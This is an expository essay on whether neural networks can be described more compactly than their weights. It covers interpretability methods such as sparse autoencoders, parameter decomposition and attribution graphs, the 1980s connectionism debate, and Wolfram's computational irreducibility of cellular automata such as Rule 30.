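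Researchers can also miss a short rule because they describe the network in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply on a clock turn multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven hours, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except zero is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power of 3, which is 5 on this clock. The networks seemed to have no simple method like the one for addition because they appear to use nearly every rotation speed until the numbers are arranged by exponent, which reveals only a few.

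Othello-GPT's architecture may also explain why it has no tidier method. A person would replay the game and flip pieces after each of up to 60 moves. The network has only eight layers, and it completes the board for each move only in its upper layers, too late to use when processing later moves. Many local rules that run in parallel and correct one another may be close to the best it can do. Similarly, Llama3-8B reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it cannot simply add the digits column by column. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models which read digits separately might use different methods.

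If this is right, the number of heuristics partly reflects the limits of the architecture and is poor evidence about K(f). But it does not show that every bag of heuristics has a short generator. The rule for Othello patterns describes what a perfect network would detect, but does not explain which neurons detect which patterns, why some patterns have no reliable neuron, or when a rule about row 4 misfires. Recording which patterns 610 single-move neurons detect would take less than two kilobytes, since each neuron needs 6 bits for its square and about 16 to mark which of that square's patterns it detects. Recording the strength of each neuron's response and its effect on later layers would take much more.

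### Describing the errors

A short rule plus a list of exceptions can be a complete explanation, like the two-part codes described earlier. Othello-GPT's top prediction is an illegal move about 0.01% of the time, or 100 times in a million positions. If these errors followed no pattern, listing them would take about 15 bits each, or 1,500 bits in total. But Othello has vastly more possible games than that, so a list of the errors in all of them could be longer than the weights. The minimum length of a complete explanation may therefore depend on whether the errors follow rules of their own.

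In some cases they do, at least statistically. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, adds three 10-digit numbers one digit at a time. Its errors are typically off by one, as if it had carried too much or too little. For each position, they calculate a "carry potential" from the column sums r₁, r₂, … to its right:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

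The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so for the hundreds digit Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model in effect estimates Φ with a random error ε, drawn from a bell curve, and rounds Φ + ε down. A small error makes no difference when Φ is 1.51, but when Φ is 0.98, an error of 0.03 changes the carry from 0 to 1. As this predicts, mistakes cluster where Φ is close to a whole number.

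Rounding and a single noise level thus describe many errors that would otherwise have to be listed separately. But the model's arithmetic is deterministic, and ε stands for whatever detail the formula leaves out. The formula can identify sums the model is likely to get wrong, but not which of two equally risky sums it will get wrong. The formula therefore shortens an approximate explanation much more than a complete one.

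Such formulas may also work only when a model uses a single method. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits one formula to how accuracy changes as the numbers get longer. The formula fitted two of three models but did not fit Gemini Pro at all, perhaps because that model uses different algorithms for different lengths. When the prompt required all three models to split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure, the formula fitted Gemini Pro too. Without such a prompt, a short account of Gemini Pro's errors would probably have to include when it switches algorithms.

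## How much behaviour human-readable descriptions recover

One can plot any explanation of a network, such as an account of Gemini Pro's arithmetic, with its length on the vertical axis and how much of the network's behaviour it reproduces on the horizontal axis. The curve κ(δ) shows the shortest possible explanation for each amount of behaviour reproduced, so every explanation researchers find lies on or above it.

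### Ways to score a description

The usual test replaces part of a network with a description of that part and measures how much worse the network predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *From States to Dynamics*, a 2026 paper on Othello-GPT, uses a standard score:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_desc) / (L_zero − L_orig)

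Here L_orig is the original model's loss, L_desc is the loss with the description in place, and L_zero is the loss when the part's output is set to zero.

A description can score highly and still make the model's predictions much worse. Zeroing one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B raises the loss by about 7.4. In one experiment in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), a description of that layer recovered 93% of this increase. The loss was still 0.52 higher than the original model's, which typically cuts the probability of the right token by about 40%.

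Researchers can also test a written description of a neuron by using it to predict the neuron's activations. In 2023, a team at OpenAI showed GPT-4 the five passages that most strongly activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL, and asked it to describe what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used only this description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more, and even a score of 0.8 leaves at least 36% of the variance unexplained. A low score may mean that the neuron has no short description, or that GPT-4 described or simulated it badly. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that the choice of method for describing and simulating neurons accounts for most of the variation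 in scores.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, applied a stricter test to single weights. They removed a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the function applied. A function passed if this recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss, restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the function applied to no more than half of the text. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, only 0.4% of the sampled weights had a function that reliably passed on new text. Even those functions identify only where a weight matters and don't describe what it contributes.

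### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons and weights may be the wrong units to describe. A sparse autoencoder instead rewrites a layer's activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction that represents a feature, fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current token, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts the directions to keep the sum close to x while nearly all the strengths are zero. People or language models then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists dictionaries with about 16,000 and 262,000 features for each of several Gemma 3 models.

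The experiments on Gemma-2-2B show what a larger dictionary gains. With 20 active features per token, one common type of autoencoder gave these results:

| Features in dictionary | Squared error | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.11 | 0.52 |
| 16,384 | 2.63 | 0.35 |
| 65,536 | 2.35 | 0.28 |

The second fourfold increase helped less than the first. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a power law plus a constant best described how the error fell as dictionaries grew, so some error would remain however large the dictionary. A curve of this form through the three squared errors above levels off at about 2.0. An unlimited dictionary would then remove about a sixth of the error at 65,536 features. Three points can't test a curve with three adjustable constants, though, and the error would level off lower if more features could be active at once.

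The 2024 paper also divided the error into three parts: features missing from the dictionary, error that a linear formula can predict from the activation, and nonlinear error. The nonlinear error harms predictions in proportion to its size, but it is harder for new autoencoders to learn, which suggests that it contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could find.

The dictionary is also long. Each direction in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, so the largest dictionary in the table contains 151 million numbers for one layer. Dictionaries of that size for all 26 layers would contain more numbers than the model has weights.

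An autoencoder can have a low reconstruction error without having learned the right features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained autoencoders on artificial data built from known features, some of which occurred only together with others. The autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features. The typical learned direction was far from that of any true feature, and the autoencoders used about ten times as many active features as the data contained. Their descriptions were therefore much longer than the one used to build the data.

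### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition describes a network's weights, whereas autoencoders describe the results of the calculations those weights perform. The method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights, and trains the components so that each input needs only a few. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the computation this takes by using simpler components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. A second network predicts which components an input needs.

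Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 9,972 active parts, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. If the other parts really are irrelevant, setting them to any strength between off and fully on should leave the output unchanged. The team tested several settings:

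| Version of the model | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts on, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only needed parts on | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only the most clearly needed parts on | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column gives the point in the original training run at which the model predicted text equally well. This measure is harsh because training has diminishing returns, so a 0.01 increase in the loss is equivalent to losing 18% of the training. By the same measure, an earlier autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 10% of the training run when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The new method did about as well while replacing all 24 matrices, but in a far smaller model.

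Parts that seem irrelevant can still matter in combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging strengths for these parts, 20 steps of search changed the predictions noticeably, and 160 steps ruined them. They don't think an explanation has to survive every such attack, since an adversary can exploit tiny effects that almost never matter in practice, but they have no firm rule for how much resistance is enough.

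The number of parts does seem to reflect something about the network. When the team varied the number available from half to four times the usual amount, a stricter count of the parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, which are related to autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. However, runs with different random seeds found different parts. The average similarity between a part's direction and its closest match in another run was about 0.5, where identical directions score 1 and untrained parts score 0.13.

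Knowing a part's role can be enough to change the model predictably. The team found a part that is active after the first character of an emoticon, and changed its write direction so that the model would complete emoticons with the "o" of a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They also chose this example because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons.

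### Training models to be readable

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to describe. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a string. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

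The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the model's choice of closing mark. The circuit performed the task almost perfectly when the researchers froze everything else at its average value.

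A circuit for closing nested lists led to a new prediction. The model detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text to measure how deeply a list is nested, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full model and found that ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake.

Individual weights are also easier to describe in sparse models, though most still failed Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test for a reliable description. In one sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed. In a pair of models trained on children's stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one.

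Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones to reach the same performance. Making a model sparser also makes it worse at predicting text, but enlarging it while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both its predictions and its readability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they do not expect sparse models to match the capability of frontier models.

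Researchers have also tried to explain existing models by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. This is preliminary evidence that the two models represent the same information, but the researchers tested the method on only two features.

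### Explaining one prompt at a time

An attribution graph traces how a model produced one output. Researchers first train transcoders to stand in for the model's MLP layers. Each transcoder feature active on the prompt becomes a node, and each connection shows how much one feature contributed to a later feature or to the output. The full graph is usually too large to read, so researchers keep only the most influential nodes and connections.

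The interpretability company Goodfire describes two ways to use the transcoders. A full replacement model uses only their features. A local replacement model also adds back whatever the features missed on a given prompt, so it keeps the original MLP outputs. A graph based on a local model can therefore match the original output exactly even though the features leave part of the calculation unexplained.

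"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), which traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that its graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried. The paper mainly presents the successes, and by its own account even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

How well transcoders match a model also depends on the test. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some transcoders on the original model's activations, then used them to replace all four MLP layers at once. The loss rose by as little as 0.18 when each transcoder still received the original inputs, but by about 3 when errors from earlier layers could reach later ones, as they would in a model that ran on the transcoders alone.

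Small graphs can be misleading in a similar way. On the prompt "The princess lost", the 67-million-weight model gives "her" a probability of 59%. Six parts alone were enough to raise this to 90%. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and the others respond to a verb that is often followed by a pronoun. But when the team searched for strengths of the remaining parts that would lower the probability, it fell below 0.05%. A graph that kept the probability at 44% under the same kind of search needed 150 parts.

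Even the longer graph is not enough to calculate the model's answer, because it records how strongly parts influenced one another on this prompt but not the functions that connect them. The graph for a similar prompt about a prince needed 160 parts, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess graph, so descriptions of different prompts can share much of their length.

Other methods describe activations in ordinary prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Anthropic's model Claude to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. AI Beat (2026) reports that the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance. In one case, when Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description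 included an intention to end the line with "rabbit".

A text can reconstruct an activation well and still contain false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training only for reconstruction increased confabulation, and developed a training method that limits it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a natural language autoencoder describes only one layer. It also needs a new text for every activation, so it does not provide a single account of the whole network.

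### Adding up the length of one explanation

Bushnaq and colleagues' model is small enough that we can estimate the length of a readable description of all its parts. They had a language model label parts in about eight words each. At six bytes a word, labels for all 9,972 parts would take up 480 KB, about half a long book. The 28 million weights in the 24 matrices take up 57 MB at 16 bits each, roughly 120 times as much.

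The account also has to include how the parts affect one another. There are about 50 million pairs of parts, so recording one byte for each pair would take 50 MB, nearly as much as the weights. If each part had only ten important connections, three bytes could record the other part and the strength of each connection. The connections would then take 300 KB in total, and the whole account would be shorter than one long book.

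Nobody has measured how many connections such an account would need, or tested how well a reader could predict the model from it. One number per connection may not be enough, because parts can interact in complicated ways inside MLP neurons. The losses reported for the method were measured by running the parts themselves, not by reading their labels. Each part has 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, and together they take up between 31 and 77 MB. The exact parts may therefore be longer than the weights they replace.

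The network that selects the parts for each token is larger still. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the model it helps to explain. The decomposition also leaves out the model's embedding table, which has another 39 million weights.

If the number of parts grew in proportion to the number of weights, a 70-billion-weight model would have about 25 million parts. Their labels alone would take up 1.2 GB, as much as 1,200 long books. Labels of the same length for the 16 million features in the GPT-4 autoencoder would take up about 770 MB and cover only one layer.

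### Whether better tools can shrink the remainder

All these methods leave an unexplained remainder. It may shrink as the tools improve, or it may consist largely of details that have no short description. Gao and colleagues say that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

There is clear evidence so far that the tools are part of the problem. Plascencia's autoencoders missed a short description that was known to exist, and program extraction reduced an exact translation from 16 million lines to three. So if the error of one type of autoencoder stops falling before it reaches zero, that is weak evidence about the network. The evidence would be stronger if unrelated methods levelled off at about the same loss for the same length of description, especially if those methods had already found the known rules in test networks.

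The smaller circuits in sparse models show that some tasks can have short mechanisms, but not that an ordinary model uses them. Better evidence would come from a method that found the same parts in an ordinary model when run with different random seeds. The labels and connections of those parts would also have to be enough by themselves for a reader or simulator to predict the model's output on new text.

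Counting the parts in larger models would also help decide between the two views. If a model with 100 times as many weights needed only a few times as many parts and connections for the same accuracy, a readable account of a large model would look much more plausible. If it needed 100 times as many, the account would stay about as long relative to the weights as it is now, and better labels would not make it short enough to read. Bushnaq and colleagues have decomposed only small models, so they cannot yet tell which will happen.

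## Whether a network's knowledge can be stated as rules

Researchers use labels, circuits and extracted programs to try to state in words or code what a network's numbers do. In the 1980s, when psychologists began to model the mind with small neural networks (an approach called connectionism), researchers were already arguing about whether such statements could be exact.

### Smolensky's two levels of description

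Before connectionism, cognitive scientists usually modelled the mind as a program that manipulates symbols, each standing for a concept that people consciously use, such as "coffee" or "voltage". In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) calls this the symbolic paradigm and its level of description the conceptual level. He proposes a subsymbolic paradigm instead, in which a concept is a pattern of activity over many units (artificial neurons) and each unit takes part in many patterns. The units and their weights make up the subconceptual level.

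Exact equations govern the activity of a network's units, with the weights as constants. Smolensky's central hypothesis is that a complete, formal and precise description of such a network is generally tractable only at the level of these units. In his view, a description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or only approximately right. He applies this to intuitive abilities such as perception and fluent speech, but expects concepts to describe fairly accurately what people do when they consciously follow instructions.

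In one of his examples, we subtract a network's pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. The remainder might include features such as hot liquid, a burnt smell and brown liquid touching porcelain. If we start with a can of coffee instead, the remainder is different. The network therefore has a family of similar patterns for coffee, which a rule about "coffee" treats as one. Anthropic's researchers used a similar contrast to find the direction for awareness of being tested, so their result may also depend partly on the prompts they compared.

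Smolensky's main example is a network that answers questions about one electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Some units represent whether each quantity rises, falls or stays the same. Each of the others represents one combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance) allows 13 of the 27 possible combinations for its three quantities, so no single unit contains the law.

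The units update hundreds of times before settling on an answer. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always answers correctly, as if it had Ohm's law written inside it. It also settles the parts of the answer in essentially the same order as a program that applies rules. But if the question contains contradictory information, the network satisfies as many of the laws as it can and violates the rest. With too little time, it makes more mistakes. Smolensky compares the rules to Newtonian mechanics, which is accurate under certain conditions although the underlying system is quantum mechanical.

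The example does not fully support the hypothesis. In a commentary printed with Smolensky's article, the philosopher Dan Lloyd notes that single units in this network stand for features of the task, so they are not below the level of concepts. "Satisfy as many circuit laws as possible" is also a short description in human terms, and it covers much of the behaviour that Ohm's law alone does not.

Smolensky writes that even if a speaker's knowledge of a language consists of a huge number of connection strengths, the science of language should still consist of laws stated in words as far as possible.

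### Whether exact rules exist

Several commentators questioned whether rules had to be approximate. Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields argued that anyone with the exact equations, and a fixed scheme for translating patterns into concepts, could calculate what happens at the conceptual level as precisely as they liked. They thought Smolensky had turned a claim about how much computation a calculation takes into a claim about what is possible in principle.

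We can predict a network's output exactly by running its units. But suppose two slightly different patterns both count as "coffee", and one leads the network to "cup" and the other to "can". No rule that mentions only "coffee" can predict which will follow. We could divide "coffee" into two finer concepts, and divide those again whenever they failed to predict the output, but the list of rules would grow each time.

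R. J. Nelson pointed out that a first-year engineering student could build any such network from ordinary digital logic if its weights were whole numbers rather than real numbers with unlimited decimals. Today's language models meet an equivalent condition because their weights have 16 bits or fewer, so each is exactly equivalent to a finite set of rules about bits. William Lycan added that if a network manipulates fine-grained representations according to precise rules, those representations are still symbols, and the only remaining question is what the rules are.

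Louise Antony and Joseph Levine asked what it could mean for a symbolic account of a network to be approximately true. If the network contains nothing like the symbols, the account gets the outputs right but explains them falsely. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, it is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful. Antony and Levine argued that if the network's structure does correspond to the symbols, the network implements the symbolic account.

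Carol Cleland objected that the lowest exact level does not always give the best explanation. In an example she borrowed from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a square peg slightly less than an inch wide fits through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole an inch across. The shapes and the rigidity of the materials explain this, and calculating the forces between all the particles would not explain it better. Similarly, a network's weights could be the only exact account of it without being the most useful one.

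### Systematic thought

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that the mind must use structured symbols because thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Structured symbols explain this because the two thoughts have the same parts in different positions, and mental processes respond to the positions. A network with a separate node for each thought could have one thought without the other.

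Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could process symbols, much as a computer's transistors run a program. But they argue that connectionism would then describe how thought is implemented, and would not be a rival theory of thought. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, states the challenge as a dilemma. A connectionist theory is inadequate if it cannot explain systematic thought, but if it does so by implementing a language of thought, it is no alternative to the language of thought theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn also deny that fine-grained features are a new idea, because symbolic theories of speech sounds and vision had long used them.

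Systematic behaviour is good evidence that part of a network's behaviour has a short description. For example, 1,000 names and 100 verbs can form 100 million sentences like "John loves Mary", but a list of those 1,100 words and one rule for combining them covers every sentence. Systematic behaviour is weaker evidence about the mechanism that produces it. Llama3-8B, for instance, gets most subtractions right by combining many heuristics.

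Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that Fodor and Pylyshyn wrongly assume that connectionists do without structured representations. Smolensky had made a similar reply, and in 1990 he published a method for building such representations out of vectors. The method gives each role in a sentence, such as the lover or the loved, its own vector. It multiplies each role's vector by the vector of the person who fills it, which gives a table of numbers, and adds the tables together. If the role vectors are perpendicular and have length one, multiplying the total by a role's vector recovers the person's vector exactly. If there are more roles than dimensions, the other people's vectors interfere slightly with the result, just as facts stored in the same weight matrix interfere with each other.

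A structured rule can therefore be exactly or only approximately true of a network, depending on the geometry of the network's vectors. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's method among several proposed answers to the challenge, but says it was generally unclear whether they succeeded.

Smolensky later gave formal rules a larger role. With the linguist Alan Prince, he developed Optimality Theory, which describes a grammar as a ranking of constraints that a sentence or word may violate only to satisfy higher-ranked ones. The constraints are supposed to be the same in all languages, so if there were ten of them, specifying one language's ranking would take only 22 bits. The idea grew out of the weighted constraints in his networks, so a system of soft constraints can, at least in theory, be described very compactly by rules.

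### Extracting rules from trained networks

In the 1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed Trepan, a program that tries to recover rules from a trained network in the form of a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to an answer. Trepan can run the network on as many invented cases as it needs, so it does not run out of examples as the tree branches. It extends the tree first where the estimated gain in agreement with the network is largest, and stops at a size the user chooses. On small problems such as diagnosing heart disease, the trees agreed with the networks in about nine cases out of ten.

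A single artificial neuron shows why closer agreement can be expensive. Suppose it approves a loan when at least 6 of 11 conditions hold. We could describe it with rules of the form "if conditions 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 9 hold, approve", and refuse every application that no rule covers. An exact description needs 462 such rules. A shorter one can ignore some conditions and approve when most of the others hold. If all combinations of conditions are equally likely, the best possible agreement is:

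| Conditions considered | Rules needed | Agreement with the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62% |
| 3 | 3 | 69% |
| 5 | 10 | 75% |
| 7 | 35 | 81% |
| 9 | 126 | 88% |
| 11 | 462 | 100% |

For a neuron that fires when at least 16 of 31 conditions hold, an exact list has about 300 million rules. The list is this long because of the type of rule it uses. Trepan also allows questions like "do at least 6 of these 11 conditions hold?", and one such question describes the first neuron exactly. Counting rules therefore means little unless we also say what a rule may contain.

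Exact rules for a whole network can be longer than the network. For example, a network might have 20 neurons that each pass on a positive sum unchanged and otherwise output zero. For any given pattern of active neurons, the network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. One rule per pattern would therefore describe the network exactly, but there may be up to 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns. The rules would also refer to weighted sums, which may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

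Huang and colleagues' program extraction, a recent successor to these methods, has the same trade-off. Its exact translations can be far too long to read, and its short programs are not guaranteed to match the model on every input.

### The expert-system argument

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that no set of readable rules can fully describe a large language model. The argument involves expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules which engineers wrote down after interviewing specialists, and which were the dominant approach to AI in the 1980s. It assumes that a model can be fully explained and derives a contradiction:

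1. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
2. Such a set of rules is functionally equivalent to an expert system.
3. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
4. So no such set of rules can cover everything the model does.

Cheng concludes that a model's truly valuable capabilities are exactly the ones that readable rules can't fully capture.

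The argument depends on what counts as a set of rules. If any finite set counts, the third premise is false, because the digital logic that runs a language model is a finite set of rules and is exactly as capable as the model. If the rules must use familiar concepts and be few enough to read, the third premise may be true of every expert system built so far, but a better set of rules might still exist. Someone who extracted a complete set from a language model would have an expert system as capable as the model.

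The history of expert systems provides some evidence about how long a set of rules would need to be. One of the largest, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computers, had more than 10,000 rules by the late 1980s. At a few hundred bytes per rule, they would fill about three long books. Engineers did not capture general intelligence in rule sets of that size, but that leaves open whether a thousand books of rules could.

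Their interviews also limited them to what specialists could put into words. Cheng cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell", which explains why interviews were not enough. Researchers who study a network have other methods, since they can test it on millions of inputs and change any of its parts.

Cheng comes close to conceding that the dispute is about length. In an ancient Chinese story, a cook named Ding carves an ox with perfect skill, and each cut depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and much else. Cheng accepts that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case, but says it would be impossible to write in practice.

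Cheng also argues that language must lose information about a continuous process because its symbols are discrete, as when no geometric term exactly fits a watermelon's shape. But a longer description can make the shape as precise as we like. For a watermelon 30 centimetres across, measuring the surface once per square millimetre takes about 280,000 numbers. Trained weights are already discrete, and PrismML's compressed model shows that they can be much coarser with little loss.

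Readable rules may not cover a whole model, but what they leave out isn't necessarily valuable. When Nanda and colleagues removed what their explanation of clock addition left out, the network's predictions improved. The unexplained part of a language model probably contains useful knowledge, but it may also include noise and mistakes.

### Which concepts the rules may use

The number of rules a description needs also depends on the reader's concepts, and people can learn new ones. Networks that do modular multiplication seemed to have no simple method until researchers described the numbers by their exponents. Smolensky mentions a network that forms the past tense of English verbs using features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Few speakers think about English this way, but a linguist can explain the terms and use them to state a rule. Defining a term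 lengthens the account slightly but can shorten every rule that uses it.

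## Predicting a network without running it

A system can have an exact, readable rule and still be very hard to predict. In *A New Kind of Science*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if predicting it takes nearly as much computation as the system itself performs. A planet in an idealized orbit is reducible, because a formula gives its position on any future date without tracing the orbit up to then.

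### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, every cell in a row is 0 or 1, and all cells update at once. A cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits define a rule, and the same bits read as a binary number give the rule its name. Rules 90 and 30 differ in only two of the eight:

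| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value, Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New value, Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its neighbours is 1. If the starting row has a single 1 at position 0, a formula gives the cell at position x after t steps. When t + x is odd, the cell is 0. When t + x is even, the cell is 1 if the binomial coefficient C(t, (t + x)/2) is odd. For example, the cell at position 3 after 5 steps is 1, because C(5, 4) = 5, which is odd.

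Large coefficients don't have to be calculated, because C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k does. Finding a cell's value after a million steps therefore only requires comparing two 20-bit numbers. For rules like this one, which produce nested patterns, the work grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, as Natal and Al-saadi (2024) note in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*.

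No one knows such a formula for Rule 30. Its pattern from a single 1 looks random in the middle, and the centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The obvious way to find the centre cell after n steps is to calculate all the cells that could affect it, which is about n²/2 cells, or half a trillion for a million steps.

### The search for a shortcut

In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about this column. The first is whether the column ever starts repeating, and the second is whether 0 and 1 occur equally often in the long run. The third, a test of irreducibility, is whether finding the nth cell always takes work at least proportional to n. Wolfram strongly suspects that it does. He tried to train a neural network to predict the column and failed.

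On the first question, Condrey (2026) proves in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that the column can never settle on a constant value, but does not rule out patterns that repeat every two or more steps. On the second, *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) shows that each centre cell has an even chance of being 1 if the starting row is random, but this result does not cover a starting row with a single 1. The third question was also still open in September 2026, when *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) discussed it without establishing a minimum amount of work.

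The general shortcut that Natal and Al-saadi found saves little work. They calculate in advance the state of the middle cell after k steps for every possible stretch of 2k + 1 cells, then use this table to jump k steps at a time. The table quadruples in size with each extra step, so the method reduces the work only from about n² to n²/log n. An ordinary program that handles many cells at once is faster in practice. With jumps of 27 steps, the method would need a 4.5-petabyte table and would have to run for about 60 years to overtake the ordinary program.

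Parts of the pattern are much easier to predict. In *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, Nersissian (2026) gives formulas for diagonals parallel to the pattern's right edge. On the eighth diagonal, the cell after n steps is 1 if C(n + 10, 14) + C(n + 1, 9) + C(n, 16) is odd. But the formulas quickly get longer. Before simplification, they have 105 terms on the 20th diagonal and 64,939 on the 44th, according to *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata*. The centre column reaches a new diagonal at every step, so no single formula covers it. Nersissian also stresses that a formula may take little computation to evaluate even when finding it takes a lot.

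### Length and predictability are separate

Irreducibility and incompressibility are different properties, and a system can have either one without the other:

| | Quick to predict | No quick method known |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
| Long description | A list of a million random phone numbers | Rule 30 with a million random cells in its starting row |

The phone numbers have no short description, but anyone can look one up at once. In the last example, the million cells to the left of the centre are random and fixed, and a user fills in 1,000 cells to the right. The task is to find the centre cell after any number of steps up to a million. Condrey shows that the right half of the row and the centre column together determine the left half. A complete description must therefore contain the million random bits, and nobody knows a quick way to calculate the centre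 cell.

This example needs the user's choice because, as Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, the fastest program for any fixed, finite result simply prints it. Nobody could store the results for all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible choices.

How far a network's weights can be compressed does not show how hard its behaviour is to predict. A model's memorized facts take a long description, but each could be quick to look up in a table. AlphaZero's training recipe is short, but nobody knows how to use the recipe to predict the network's evaluation of a chess opening without doing the training.

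### Wolfram and Ball on trained networks

Wolfram's August 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* applies irreducibility to neural networks. He replaces the network with a grid in which each position uses one of two simple rules. Training switches the rule at a random position and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that dies out after exactly 50 steps. The method succeeded, but different runs produced different grids, and he could not recognize a mechanism in most of them.

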